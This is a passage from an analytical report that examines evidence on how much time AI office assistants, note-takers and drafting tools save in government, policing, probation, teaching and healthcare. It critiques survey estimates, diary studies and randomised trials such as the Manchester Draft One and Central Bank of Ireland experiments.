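
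The forecast is also high compared with the institute's later estimate that AI could support 33 percent of working time in healthcare. To free 20 percent of the week from that 33 percent, AI would have to cut the time spent on supported activities by about 60 percent, including the time spent prompting it and checking its output. In their 2026 paper, Esnaashari and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2023 survey, revisited the forecast and were less hopeful, suggesting that higher demands might absorb the time AI saved.

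## Trials of AI office assistants in government

Governments have run trials of AI office assistants to try to measure effects that exposure scores cannot show, such as whether staff finish their email sooner. The main trials ran between autumn 2024 and spring 2025, and most of them tested Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The main difficulty in these trials is estimating how long the work would have taken without the tool. The weakest trials relied on users' guesses. One department compared its users with colleagues who had no licence, and a central bank used the most reliable method, assigning the tool at random.

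### Where the 26 minutes came from

The figure British ministers quote, an average saving of 26 minutes a day, comes from the largest and simplest trial. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), twelve organisations, including the Home Office, the tax authority and the Welsh Government, gave Copilot to 20,000 staff from 30 September to 31 December 2024. The trial had no comparison group. Towards the end, a survey asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day, offering ranges from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts calculated the average by replacing each range with its midpoint and counting the top one as 60 minutes.

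Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown was therefore right to presume that officials had averaged users' own estimates. But the answers rule out the worst case, in which a few users save hours and everyone else saves nothing. Since no answer counted for more than 60 minutes, at least 43 percent of respondents must have reported a saving. Only 17 percent noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving over half an hour a day.

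The analysis barely covers administrative assistants, the most junior grade, who gave 14 answers. The technology department estimates that they spend more of their time on routine tasks than any other grade does.

The UK government published the time saved in three forms: 26 minutes a day, 1,130 staff-years, and, in its press release, "nearly 2 working weeks". The first two agree, but the third does not match them. Over 225 working days, 26 minutes a day comes to 97.5 hours, or 13 days of seven and a half hours, which is more than two and a half working weeks. Someone probably read the 13 days as calendar days, one short of a fortnight. If so, the headline understated the saving by about a quarter. Markson, in *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, reports the same conversion done correctly for a separate trial of coding assistants, where 56 minutes a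 day became 28 working days a year.

When survey answers are given as ranges, the average can also depend heavily on which value is used for each range. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) reports how 1,713 Copilot users answered a similar question. Thirty percent said they saved more than an hour a day, 33 percent said 30 to 60 minutes, 27 percent said less than 30 minutes, and the rest reported no saving. The average is 37 minutes a day using midpoints and a 60-minute cap, as in the cross-government trial, and 28 minutes using the bottom of each range.

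The cap could also make the estimate too low. If the people who saved more than an hour saved an hour and a half, the 37 minutes would become 46. The same answers could therefore support any figure from 28 to 46 minutes, even if they are accurate.

### The people who did not answer

According to a note to the UK government press release, officials averaged the savings "across the full cohort of 20,000 individuals". Only 7,115 of those individuals (36 percent) answered the survey, so the estimate of 1,130 staff-years assumes that the other 12,885 saved as much time on average.

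They probably saved less. Only 2 percent of survey respondents had never used Copilot, while Microsoft's usage data showed that about 20 percent of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. The two measures differ slightly, because someone could have tried Copilot in October and then given up, but the gap suggests that the survey missed many of the people who had little use for the tool. The next table shows how much this could matter.

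| Saving by those who did not answer | Average for all 20,000 | Staff-years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as those who answered | 26 minutes a day | 1,130 |
| Half as much | about 18 minutes | about 770 |
| Nothing | about 9 minutes | about 400 |

The last row is too pessimistic, since many people who use a tool every day still ignore surveys about it. The middle row is only an illustration, but it is easier to believe than the first.

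Those who did answer had a reason to be generous, because a user who hopes to keep a licence is unlikely to choose the lowest range. The survey came late in the trial, and 82 percent of users said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot. The Department for Work and Pensions acknowledges the same bias in its own survey, and adds that people who are unsure which range applies, or who feel positive about a trial, may give a favourable answer.

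Some self-reported savings have no clear unit. Pennsylvania's state government trained 175 employees to use ChatGPT and reported an average saving of 95 minutes "when they utilized it" for drafting and summarising long documents, according to *NJSPL Co-Principal Investigator Gregory Porumbescu Co-Authors Report on Government Officials’ AI Use* (McCue, 2026). The figure could mean 95 minutes per document or per day of use, but almost certainly not per working day, so it is not directly comparable with the British figure of 26 minutes. If it means per day of use, an employee who used ChatGPT on one working day in four would save an average of 24 minutes per working day, nearly the same as the British result.

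Usage records offer a rough check on claims about a whole group. The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, published its own evaluation, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Microsoft's dashboard recorded an average of 72 Copilot actions per user over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. If the average licence holder in that department saved 26 minutes a day, each action must have saved about 23 minutes on average. Using Copilot to summarise a long meeting might well save that much time, but using it to polish an email would not. These records cover only one department, and others may have used Copilot more.

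### What the diaries left out of the saving

The same department tried to improve on the survey with a diary study. It gave about 70 percent of its 1,000 Copilot licences to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. It asked licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November 2024, recording every task they used Copilot for, how long the task took, and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. They also recorded whether they used Copilot's output and whether they would have done the task at all without it. The department received 300 usable diaries covering 1,424 tasks.

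The last two questions help correct an error that a simple survey cannot detect. Suppose an official spends half an hour getting Copilot to produce an illustration for a slide and guesses that drawing it would have taken three hours. This looks like a saving of two and a half hours, but if the official would never have drawn one, Copilot has added half an hour of work. The Department for Business and Trade counted the time spent on such tasks as lost, and did the same when people threw the output away. This changed the average result for images from a saving of an hour and a half to a loss of half an hour.

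The department published these corrections separately for each type of task. Multiplying each average by the number of times people did the task gives a rough total for 15 of the 16 types. The total excludes checking one's own writing, because the department gave only a corrected figure for it.

| Calculation | Total for all diaries | Per diary, per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Users' own estimates | about 1,390 hours | 56 minutes |
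| After correcting for unused output | about 1,160 hours | 47 minutes |
| After also correcting for tasks they would not have done | about 600 hours | 24 minutes |

The correction removes more than half of the apparent saving, mostly by excluding tasks that people did only because they had Copilot. The remaining 24 minutes is close to the cross-government figure of 26 minutes, but this is weak confirmation because the cross-government survey asked for one overall estimate and made no such correction. If its users also counted tasks they would otherwise have skipped, the 26-minute figure is too high.

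The correction is right for judging whether Copilot reduces the time spent on existing paperwork, but it may be too harsh for judging whether Copilot is worth having. If someone would never have read a 90-page report, the correction counts the ten minutes they spend on a summary as pure loss, even though they may benefit from it.

Like the survey, the diaries are missing many people. About 32 percent of licence holders returned one, and 82 percent of those were volunteers, who had to agree to take part in the evaluation to get a licence. More than one in three volunteers returned a usable diary, compared with fewer than one in five of the people who received a licence at random. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups, which is reassuring, but the comparison leaves out everyone who didn't reply. If the people who didn't return a diary saved no time, the average for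 all licence holders would be about 8 minutes a day. Since around two thirds of licence holders used Copilot in a typical week, the true average is probably between 8 and 24 minutes.

### Eleven people and a stopwatch

Even staff who keep careful diaries of their work have to guess how long a task would have taken without AI. The Department for Business and Trade therefore watched 11 staff do set tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and had an analyst score the results out of 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

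| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising two reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing an email | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making a PowerPoint slide | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Copilot users finished the slide almost eight minutes sooner, but someone would have had to spend time correcting it. They were slower and less accurate at data analysis.

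Only three people summarised the reports and wrote the email with Copilot, and only two did so without it, so one slow reader could account for much of the 29-minute difference. The people without Copilot were colleagues whom diarists had named as having a similar job, and the two groups may have differed in skill. The department says the results should only supplement its other findings.

Its conclusion is less cautious, stating that the sessions showed trends similar to the diaries, which suggests that bias had little effect on the reported savings. The trends did match for summaries and email, but not for data analysis, where the diaries showed a corrected saving of 36 minutes per task and the observed users lost more than four minutes. For slides, the diaries showed no saving, while the observed users were faster but produced worse work.

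The department also found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, a finding Markson repeats. This does not prove that productivity did not rise, because the evaluators collected little data on the question, which was not one of their main aims. They asked six colleagues without licences, who had noticed no improvement in the people around them, but a colleague would have trouble noticing that somebody else had saved 24 minutes.

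### Users compared with colleagues who had no licence

The Department for Work and Pensions tested whether staff with Copilot reported spending less time on routine tasks than staff without it, rather than asking users to imagine working without it. Between October 2024 and March 2025 it gave licences to 3,549 staff. It then surveyed them and a sample of staff without licences, chosen to have a similar mix of grades and business areas. 1,716 licence holders and 2,535 others responded. Both groups reported how much time they spent each day on eight tasks, such as writing email, searching for information and summarising meetings.

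The Department for Work and Pensions estimates that AI office assistants saved users 19 minutes a day compared with non-users, after adjusting for differences in grade, age, type of job and other characteristics. This design is better than a survey of users alone, and both groups reported what they did rather than how much time they believed they had saved. But the estimate depends on one adjustment, and the department may have misinterpreted it.

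The estimated time saving from Copilot was 10 minutes before the department adjusted for anything, and 10 to 12 minutes after it adjusted for business area, grade, gender, age, job and health. The estimate rose to 19 minutes only when the analysts also adjusted for people's interest in AI. Their explanation is that people who are enthusiastic about AI tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, perhaps because they like to experiment or refine their emails, so a simple comparison understates how much time Copilot saves them.

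This may be correct, but the department measured that interest after people had used Copilot for months, by asking them to recall how much they had wanted a licence when they first heard about it. Someone who found Copilot useful may remember having been keener than they were, and the department acknowledges that using the tool may have influenced the answers. The two groups also differed more in this interest than in any other characteristic the evaluators tested. Because the comparison group had few equally keen people, the adjustment relies heavily on the statistical model. Users reported less time in every version of the analysis, so the direction of the result is fairly secure, but the difference could easily be 10 minutes instead of 19.

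A second problem is that the department presents the figure as the total time saved per day across eight tasks, but it analysed an average over the eight. Its separate estimates for each task range from 9 minutes a day for meeting notes to 26 for searching, with an average of 19.4 minutes and a sum of 155 minutes.

The 19 minutes therefore looks like the saving per type of task. Someone who did all eight every day would save more than two and a half hours, which is very hard to reconcile with only 30 percent of the same users estimating that they saved even one hour. Some people presumably do only a few of the tasks, but even three would save them nearly an hour. The 19 minutes and the 26 minutes from the cross-government trial measure different things, so the slightly lower figure should not be attributed to a stricter method.

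The estimates for single tasks also suggest that the comparison reflected more than Copilot's effect. Licence holders apparently saved 19 minutes a day on scheduling meetings, one of the tasks Copilot did worst in the Department for Business and Trade's diaries. That evaluation had only 14 cases of scheduling, so it is weak evidence by itself. Still, if licence holders spend less time on a task that Copilot hardly helps with, they may differ from their colleagues in some way the analysts did not measure, perhaps by having fewer meetings to arrange. Such a difference could inflate the savings on other tasks too.

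The trial also excluded frontline staff who deal with the public, such as those in Jobcentres, because the Department for Work and Pensions gave licences only to corporate staff. The evaluation therefore cannot show how much time Copilot saves on the records of a benefits interview. The UK government press release quotes a work coach "involved in the trial" who used Copilot to help a self-employed customer write social media posts, although work coaches normally work in Jobcentres. The coach may have used the free version of Copilot that the department gave all its staff in April 2025, two months before the press release.

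The cross-government survey included frontline staff in its "operational delivery" category, which covers caseworkers and people who deal with public enquiries. They were among the most satisfied users, and around 75 percent agreed that Copilot improved their productivity. But such agreement is even weaker evidence of a productivity gain than users' estimates of minutes saved.

### A randomised trial at the Central Bank of Ireland

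When a trial assigns an AI tool at random, enthusiasts are no more likely than other staff to receive it. *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, which prevents them from choosing the most flattering result afterwards.

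Participants chose to answer questions about either an insurer's report on its solvency and financial condition or a large set of insurance data. Everyone first did a shorter version of their task without AI, so that the researchers could measure their initial ability. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to do the main task with or without a web application built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The people marking the answers did not know who had used the application.

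| Task | Measure | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Time | 33 minutes | 50 minutes | 34% less |
| Documents | Quality, out of 4 | 2.21 | 1.89 | 17% higher |
| Data | Time | 33.5 minutes | 32.5 minutes | Not significant |
| Data | Quality, out of 40 | 32.3 | 36.5 | 12% lower |

The 17-minute saving on documents is the best evidence from any of these trials that a general assistant can speed up office work. Participants timed themselves, and the researchers could not enforce the time limit. But recording the time for a task they had just finished was much easier than estimating an average daily saving, and nobody had to guess how long the task would have taken without AI. The true saving may be larger, because some participants spent time exploring the tool and checking its answers against the report.

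The gain in quality is less certain. Two of the questions could be answered with a plain "yes" or "no", and a quarter to a third of the people without AI did roughly that. Such answers scored 0 or 1 out of 4. The AI tended to give fuller answers whether or not they were needed, so part of its advantage may be due to length. After the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds and their scores on the first test, the improvement fell from 0.32 points to about 0.23 points, which is a 12 percent gain.

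AI helped more with questions whose answer was in one section of the report than with questions that required information from all over it. The people who had scored lowest on the first test gained the most. Those in the top half also finished sooner with AI, but they had less room to improve.

On the data task, participants without AI had a spreadsheet with pivot tables, which summarise data automatically. Many of them were specialists who had picked the task because it suited them. Of 67 participants, 49 had scored full marks on the first test, so AI had little room to improve accuracy, and it made participants less accurate. The result might have been different for staff who do not know how to use pivot tables.

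Around a quarter of participants dropped out, some because of holidays or other work. If people who disliked the tool were more likely to drop out, the results make the tool look better than it was. The experiment also took place in one week, during which the application failed for up to three hours at a time.

The 34 percent time saving applies only to work like the task that Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested, which was finding answers in long reports. An official who spends five hours a week on this would save about an hour and 40 minutes, while one who spends half an hour would save about ten minutes. Writing up a case is a different task, so the trial with the strongest design is the least relevant to the records that frontline workers keep.

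### What the trials show about each task

Savings vary widely between tasks, which the averages do not show. The next table compares three British sources, using the corrected figures from the diaries. The columns use different units, so they cannot be added or ranked against one another. The cross-government report does not state whether its savings by task are per day or per occasion.

| Task | Government Digital Service, survey | Department for Business and Trade, diaries, per task | Department for Work and Pensions, comparison, per day |
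|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 24 min saved | 78 min saved | 20 min saved |
| Summarising research | No figure | 48 min saved | 24 min saved |
| Summarising meetings | No figure | 42 min saved | 9 min saved |
| Writing email | No figure | 12 min saved | 25 min saved |
| Data analysis | No figure | 36 min saved | 15 min saved |
| Presentations | 19 min saved | No saving | No figure |
| Scheduling meetings | 9 min saved | 36 min lost | 19 min saved |

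The evidence for time savings is strongest for summarising long documents. Users reported a saving, and both the comparison with colleagues and the observed sessions showed one. The Irish experiment, which was randomised, also found a saving on a closely related task. Drafting also got good results wherever evaluators asked about it, but short emails were the only drafting timed in any of these trials.

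The time saved on email is much less certain. Licence holders at the Department for Work and Pensions appeared to spend 25 minutes less on it each day. At the Department for Business and Trade, observations of five people writing one email showed a difference of 13 seconds, or about 3 percent. Five people are too few to be conclusive, but 3 percent is far below the 70 percent that the government's press release suggested AI could save on email.

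The results for meetings are easier to reconcile. Summarising or transcribing a meeting was the most common use in the diaries, and someone who would otherwise have typed up the minutes, such as a committee secretary, could plausibly save 42 minutes. But many people without Copilot take few notes, so colleagues who have it cannot save much time on them. This would explain why the Department for Work and Pensions found its smallest saving in this task. It also fits the diaries, where correcting for unused output and extra tasks reduced the saving on meetings from 1.2 hours to 0.7.

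Users who reported in the diaries that AI saved them time on data analysis were probably wrong. Work done with AI was less accurate and no faster in both the observed sessions and the Irish experiment. In the cross-government trial, no more than 23 percent of licence holders used Copilot in Excel, and users at the Department for Work and Pensions told interviewers that it struggled with complex data.

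Users interviewed at the Department for Business and Trade thought Copilot worked best in roles with a lot of administration or large volumes of documents, and less well in legal and policy roles, where each word may matter. Neurodiverse staff were more satisfied than others. One user with a hearing disability could now take a sip of water in a meeting without worrying about missing something, which is a benefit even if it saves the department no time.

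### Tools that departments have already replaced

All of these trials tested tools from 2024 or early 2025, and the models available by late 2026 are much more capable. The findings most likely to be out of date are those about what Copilot or GPT-4o could not do, such as analyse a spreadsheet or gather facts from across a report. The Department for Work and Pensions published its results ten months after its trial ended and warned that they might not apply to newer versions of Copilot.

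The Department for Business and Trade trialled Redbox, a tool it developed for its own staff, from December 2024 to March 2025. Its evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), came out on 28 September 2026, 18 months after the trial ended. By then the government had replaced both the tool and the department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade that July.

Redbox began as a product of the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which closed its own version in 2025, according to an extract from the developers' blog on Apolitical, a website for public servants. The Department for Business and Trade (2026) had meanwhile turned its version into DBT Assist, which gives staff separate functions, rather than a general chatbot, for repeated jobs such as checking the quality of advice to ministers or extracting information about companies from internal databases.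 The developers concluded that generic AI falls short on such jobs. If they are right, trials of general assistants may underestimate what a department could save with software built for its own tasks.

There is less evidence so far about these newer tools than about Copilot. In a post about Ask DBT, which answers staff questions from the intranet, the Department for Business and Trade (2026) reported that over 30 percent of people in the trial had used it and that it had shown "clear potential to free up time", but neither finding measures time saved. These evaluations tested AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps without a new instruction for each, even less. Some participants in the cross-government trial tried Copilot's agents and found that they struggled to identify which documents in a folder an answer had come from.

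The doubts about the 26 minutes come from the survey, so better models will not resolve them. A convincing trial need not be expensive. The Department for Business and Trade gave about 300 of its licences to randomly chosen staff, which is the difficult part of a randomised trial. If it had also asked 300 randomly chosen staff without licences to keep the same kind of diary, recording how long they spent on email, reports and meetings, it could have compared the two groups directly instead of relying on guesses about how long the work takes without Copilot.

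## AI-drafted case notes, reports and lesson plans

Many frontline workers repeatedly write the same kind of document. Probation officers write up meetings, patrol officers report incidents and teachers plan lessons. AI set up for one kind of document should save more time than a general AI office assistant, and governments and vendors have made some of their largest claims for it. The evidence for these claims ranges from randomised trials to a single assumed number, which is the basis for the largest claimed total, for probation in England and Wales.

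### Ten minutes times 1.2 million meetings

Justice Transcribe, the probation note-taker described earlier, reached the whole service within about a year. The Ministry of Justice piloted AI transcription with probation staff in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales. In October 2025 David Lammy, then justice secretary, said a thousand officers would get the tool (So, 2025, *UK justice ministry to implement AI-powered transcription tool for offender conversations*). All probation officers received it between February and March 2026, according to Scottish Legal News' *England* (2026).

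The ministry has published running totals of the meetings summarised. The daily averages in the next table come from those totals and include weekends. The ministry published the hours in the first three rows, and the hours in the last row are calculated using the same assumption.

| Total up to | Meetings summarised | Hours, at ten minutes each | Meetings a day since the previous total |
|---|---|---|---|
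| 12 February 2026 | 150,000 | 25,000 | about 1,200 |
| 2 June 2026 | 800,000 | 133,000 | about 5,900 |
| 29 July 2026 | 1.2 million | 200,000 | about 7,000 |
| 14 September 2026 | 1.5 million | 250,000 | about 6,400 |

The meeting counts come from the software's own records, so they are good evidence that officers use the tool and have kept using it months after they got it. But the ministry does not say what share of all probation meetings these are. Use per officer seems to have fallen as the tool spread. If about a thousand officers had it until February, they each summarised an average of around 1.6 meetings per weekday. Since June, the average has been about 0.8 across the 12,000 officers who now have it. The early users may have been keener or had more suitable meetings, so any time they saved may be more than the average officer saves.

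The estimate of hours saved is much weaker evidence. It assumes a saving of ten minutes per meeting, a figure from Probation Workforce Transformation, a team within the prison and probation service, which called it a "broad operational assumption". The Ministry of Justice has used the figure unchanged since its first release in February 2026. Nobody derived it from the 1.2 million meetings, so the growing total of hours adds no information about how much time is saved per meeting. If the true net saving were five minutes, the total would be 100,000 hours instead of 200,000, and if it were two minutes, 40,000.

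The ministry acknowledged this in its data releases, where it called the total illustrative and said it took no account of the length or type of meeting, or of the quality of the summary. Elsewhere it left out most of these caveats. Solicitor News' *Justice transcribes data records over 1 million probation meetings, summarised* reports that the ministry told Parliament the first 800,000 meetings represented around 130,000 hours saved, though it did mention the ten-minute estimate. The ministry has also said that officers have used the tool more than a million times and that it "has saved more than 160,000 hours", in the article's words. A million meetings at ten minutes each is 167,000 hours, so this figure almost certainly comes from the same multiplication.

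The pilot produced a more striking figure, a 75 percent reduction in note-taking time, but the Ministry of Justice does not say how it was measured. The reduction frees up officers' time if "note-taking" means typing up the record afterwards, but not if it means writing notes during the meeting.

If it means typing up, and the ten-minute saving is also right, a note used to take 13 minutes 20 seconds and now takes 3 minutes 20 seconds. In that time the officer has to read the draft, correct it, add what the microphone missed and get the text into the case management system. That is possible for a routine appointment but very quick for one in which somebody disclosed that they had started drinking again.

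By June 2026 staff had submitted 63,000 reviews in the application, with an average rating of 4.7 stars out of 5. That is at most one review for every 12 or 13 meetings, and the Ministry of Justice warns that the reviews may not represent all users. They are good evidence that many officers like the tool, but not that it saves them ten minutes, because an officer could also give five stars for better notes or for relief from tedious typing.

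### Where the 450,000 hours came from

In October 2026 the National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement* presented Justice Transcribe as a practical example for other public bodies. Scottish Legal News, citing the report, said the tool could save an estimated 450,000 staff hours a year. The estimate looks like independent confirmation because it comes from the government's auditor.

The auditors most likely repeated a forecast, because the Ministry of Justice had published the same number in June as a forecast for the staff who manage people's sentences. Nothing suggests that the auditors timed anyone. The ministry described the forecast as a model with three inputs: how many staff would adopt the tool, how much time it would save per meeting, and how many meetings there would be in a year. It did not publish the value of any of them.

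If the model also assumes ten minutes a meeting, 450,000 hours requires 2.7 million meetings a year. Officers summarised about 700,000 between 2 June and 14 September, a rate of nearly 2.5 million a year, which would give about 410,000 hours. The assumed number of meetings is therefore reasonable, and the forecast's accuracy depends on the number of minutes assumed per meeting.

The total is also less impressive per person. Divided among 12,000 officers, 450,000 hours a year is 37.5 hours each, or about one working week. Over 44 working weeks, that is about 50 minutes a week, less than the hour and 20 minutes calculated earlier from the time diaries and an invented 40 percent saving. The official forecast is large mainly because the service is large, and a saving of 50 minutes a week is plausible.

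According to Civil Service World, the ministry said the tool could free up "18,750 calendar days" a year, which is 450,000 hours divided by 24. Divided by a 7.4-hour working day, the same forecast is about 60,800 days, so the ministry's conversion made the saving look less than a third as large.

### Police reports in New Hampshire

American police departments have a similar tool, Draft One, which researchers have tested properly. Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, sells the software, which transcribes the camera's audio and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a report. The officer enters the type of crime, its severity and whether there was an arrest, then fills in missing details, edits the draft and signs it.

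Axon's publicity relied on a testimonial from the police in Fort Collins, Colorado. Police Magazine quoted a sergeant there who reported an 82 percent decrease in time spent writing reports. According to the Californian broadcaster KQED, the department also found that reports took eight minutes with Draft One and 23 without. That is a decrease of 65 percent. Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* reports that Axon's head, Smith, told investors that at least half of a police department's workload could be automated, a claim that a sergeant in Pima County called absurd.

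Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested the claim about report-writing time with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual, and registered their analysis in advance. For 755 reports, they measured the time between an officer opening the report and submitting it for review, using logs from the police records system rather than officers' estimates.

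The study found no significant effect on how long reports took. In the main analysis, reports by officers with the tool took 30 minutes less on average, but the margin of error ranged from 107 minutes less to 48 minutes more. A few reports that stayed open for many hours had distorted the averages. If an officer opens a report, leaves to attend a burglary and finishes it later, the log can show five hours for about 40 minutes of writing.

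A second analysis used the logarithm of the time, which gives these extreme reports less weight and so is the better guide to an ordinary report. It estimated a saving of about 2 percent, and the published standard error implies a plausible range from roughly 20 percent less time to 20 percent more. A typical report in the comparison group took about 43 minutes, so Draft One might have saved up to nine minutes or added up to eight.

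Adams and colleagues conclude that departments can expect no time savings, which goes a little further than this range supports. They describe the trial as large enough to detect a saving of ten minutes, but they based that calculation on past reports, whose times varied far less than those in the trial. The trial could easily have missed a saving of five minutes, but not one of 65 or 82 percent. The results held up in several other checks, including a comparison of 6,084 reports over a whole year. Among reports finished within four hours, officers with the tool took two minutes longer on average, and a saving of more than about six minutes looks unlikely. However, leaving out reports because they took a long time can bias the comparison.

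The researchers suggest two explanations. Many officers already paste in standard wording for common offences, so filling the gaps in an AI draft may be much like filling the gaps in a template. Draft One also produced only the narrative part of the report, so officers still had to make a separate entry for each victim, witness, suspect and item of property or evidence.

Users' own estimates are very different. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a drafting system whose police users said it saved them 21.93 minutes per report, or 41.81 percent of the usual time. At that rate, a report would usually take about 52 minutes, close to the 55-minute average in Manchester before the trial. The documents were probably similar in length, so a 42 percent saving in Manchester would have been easy to detect. The two systems may differ in quality, but the simpler explanation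 is that the users overestimated their saving.

The police department in Anchorage, Alaska, tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it. The digital rights group EFF, which campaigns against much police technology, reported that the department's deputy chief had hoped for significant time savings but found that reviewing the drafts used up much of the time officers saved.

Later research has not supported the claim that AI saves police time on reports. *From Weapons to Events* (November 2026), a paper on AI analysis of body-camera video, still cites a randomised trial that found no change in completion time. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation that opposes AI-written police reports, describes a newer study in which 92 experienced supervisors judged reports without knowing which ones AI had drafted. They rated the AI-assisted reports less accurate, so even if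 AI made reports faster to write, they might need more work later.

The Manchester officers with Draft One used a 2024 version built on GPT-4. Today's models write better drafts that probably need less correction, so officers may well spend less time on the narrative now. But a better model won't reduce the time they spend on entries about witnesses and property unless someone connects it to the records system.

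### A witness statement that took longer

The closest British police equivalent is Hertfordshire Constabulary's trial, which created the extra disclosure work mentioned earlier. Officers there interview some victims of domestic abuse by video. The force tried a tool called ADA, which transcribed the interview and drafted a witness statement, a risk assessment and a case handover summary. It drafted the statement in two or three minutes.

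*An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) found that most users thought the tool had sped up their work, but the police force's performance data suggested the opposite.

| Type of call | Extra time on the video call | Extra time on administration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal investigation | 6 minutes | 48 minutes | 54 minutes |
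| No crime recorded | 2 minutes | 12 minutes | 14 minutes |

The evaluators combined these into an average increase of 18.5 minutes per incident, which matches the two totals if investigations make up about 11 percent of calls, the share that needed a witness statement. The increase was much larger, nearly an hour, on the calls for which the force most wanted help. At the usual number of incidents per officer, the average increase would add between about 45 minutes and a little over an hour to each shift.

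The tool may not have caused all of the increase, since this was not a randomised trial. Officers were still helping to develop the tool as they used it, and many worked in the video unit only briefly, so they had little time to get good at it. The evaluators also think officers may have asked more careful questions, which would lengthen the call for a good reason. The extra 12 minutes of administration on calls with no crime is odd, since few of those should have needed a witness statement. Perhaps the tool's other documents took time to check, or officers used it on calls that were already more complicated.

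The interviews help explain why people disagreed about the tool. An officer with dyslexia reported a "huge" time saving, but officers who already wrote good statements saved less because they rewrote much of the draft. A statement has to sound like the witness, but the tool wrote that a man "ceased his attempt to strangle me of his own accord". In the officer's version, he released his hands. The evaluators thought a diligent officer might rework half of such a passage.

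The video unit also takes too few statements for the tool to save much time there. Its officers handled 5,693 incidents in two years and took statements in 11 percent of them, or about 630. Even if a later version saved half an hour on each statement, the unit would gain about 157 hours a year, less than a tenth of one officer's time. Developing the tool had already taken the equivalent of two full-time officers. To recover that time, the force would have to use the tool well beyond the video unit. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird evaluated only the first version and supported further work on the second, which was ready for testing.

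### Lesson plans

Teachers provide the best evidence that generative AI can shorten a specific writing task. The Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* describes a trial in English schools that the foundation and a charity funded. Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024) recruited 259 science teachers of pupils aged 11 to 13 in 68 schools and randomly assigned each school to one of two groups. For ten weeks in the summer of 2024, teachers in one group used ChatGPT, with an online guide, to prepare lessons and resources. Teachers in the other group agreed not to use generative AI for planning.

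Teachers with ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week on lesson preparation, 31 percent less than the 81.5 minutes in the comparison group. A panel of experts, who did not know which group had produced each resource, found no apparent difference in quality.

The teachers presumably reported their own planning times, since they plan on paper, at home and in several programs at once, and no computer log could capture all of that. They also knew which group they were in, and those asked to try a time-saving tool may have been inclined to report less time. But they only had to say how long they had spent, not how much they had saved, and the groups were assigned at random. This makes the evidence much stronger than the cross-government Copilot survey.

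The 25 minutes covers only science lessons for two year groups. When the UK government promoted AI for lesson planning in 2025, it said teachers spent nearly 100 minutes a day on planning in total. If ChatGPT cut all of that by 31 percent, a teacher would save about half an hour a day. That is a big assumption, because a tool that writes a good quiz on photosynthesis may be less useful for planning a discussion of a poem the class has been reading for a month. The comparison was also with teachers who used no AI, so a school where half the staff already use a chatbot for planning would gain less from introducing one.

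Lesson plans are easier for AI to draft than case notes. A lesson plan doesn't record past events, so it cannot misreport them, and many different plans would work equally well. A science teacher can spot a wrong fact about photosynthesis by reading the plan, while an officer checking a statement has to remember what the witness said or listen to it again. The trial is therefore good evidence on using AI to prepare teaching materials, but provides little evidence on using it for a teacher's records of behaviour or attendance.

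### Doctors and social workers

Hospitals and clinics have used AI note-takers, or AI scribes, for longer than most public services. A 2026 study by Rotenstein and colleagues found that scribes saved clinicians about 13 minutes for every eight hours of scheduled patient time and did not reduce their work after hours, according to comments by Adams, who led the Manchester trial, quoted by the ACLU. The clinicians had opted in, so they were probably keener than average.

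Thirteen minutes is 2.7 percent of eight hours. If those hours were all half-hour appointments, the scribe would save about 49 seconds per appointment, whereas the Ministry of Justice assumes a saving of ten minutes per probation meeting. The gap may be partly because clinicians did not use the scribe for every patient. They may also have had less time to save, because many doctors already type during the appointment, dictate, or reuse text from the last visit. A probation officer who writes everything up from handwritten notes at the end of the day has more to gain.

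A small experiment suggests that good drafts don't necessarily save time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on whether patients were following their treatment. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed only around 8 percent of the text, but did not report a significant time saving. They were responsible for the reports, so they had to read them in full. The experiment relied on three physicians' ratings of their own experience and did not time their work, so it can only illustrate one possible reason why good drafts might not save time.

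These results apply most directly to NHS clinicians, who are public servants and do similar work, although they use different record systems. They apply less well to social workers, whose conversations are longer and whose records have other uses. A doctor's note may be a few lines on one complaint, while a social care assessment covers someone's health, home, family and money, and a council may use it to decide what support to pay for.

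The council note-takers described earlier could therefore save more time per document than a scribe does. The Hertfordshire trial is a reason not to assume they will, because it also involved long, distressing conversations and several documents from one recording. In the North Carolina workload study, a child welfare caseworker who handled only assessments spent about 12 percent of working time recording case information. If a note-taker drafted 60 percent of those records and saved 40 percent of the time on them, the caseworker would gain about an hour in a 37-hour week. If it saved as little as Draft One apparently did, the gain would be about three minutes a week.

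### Why the results differ

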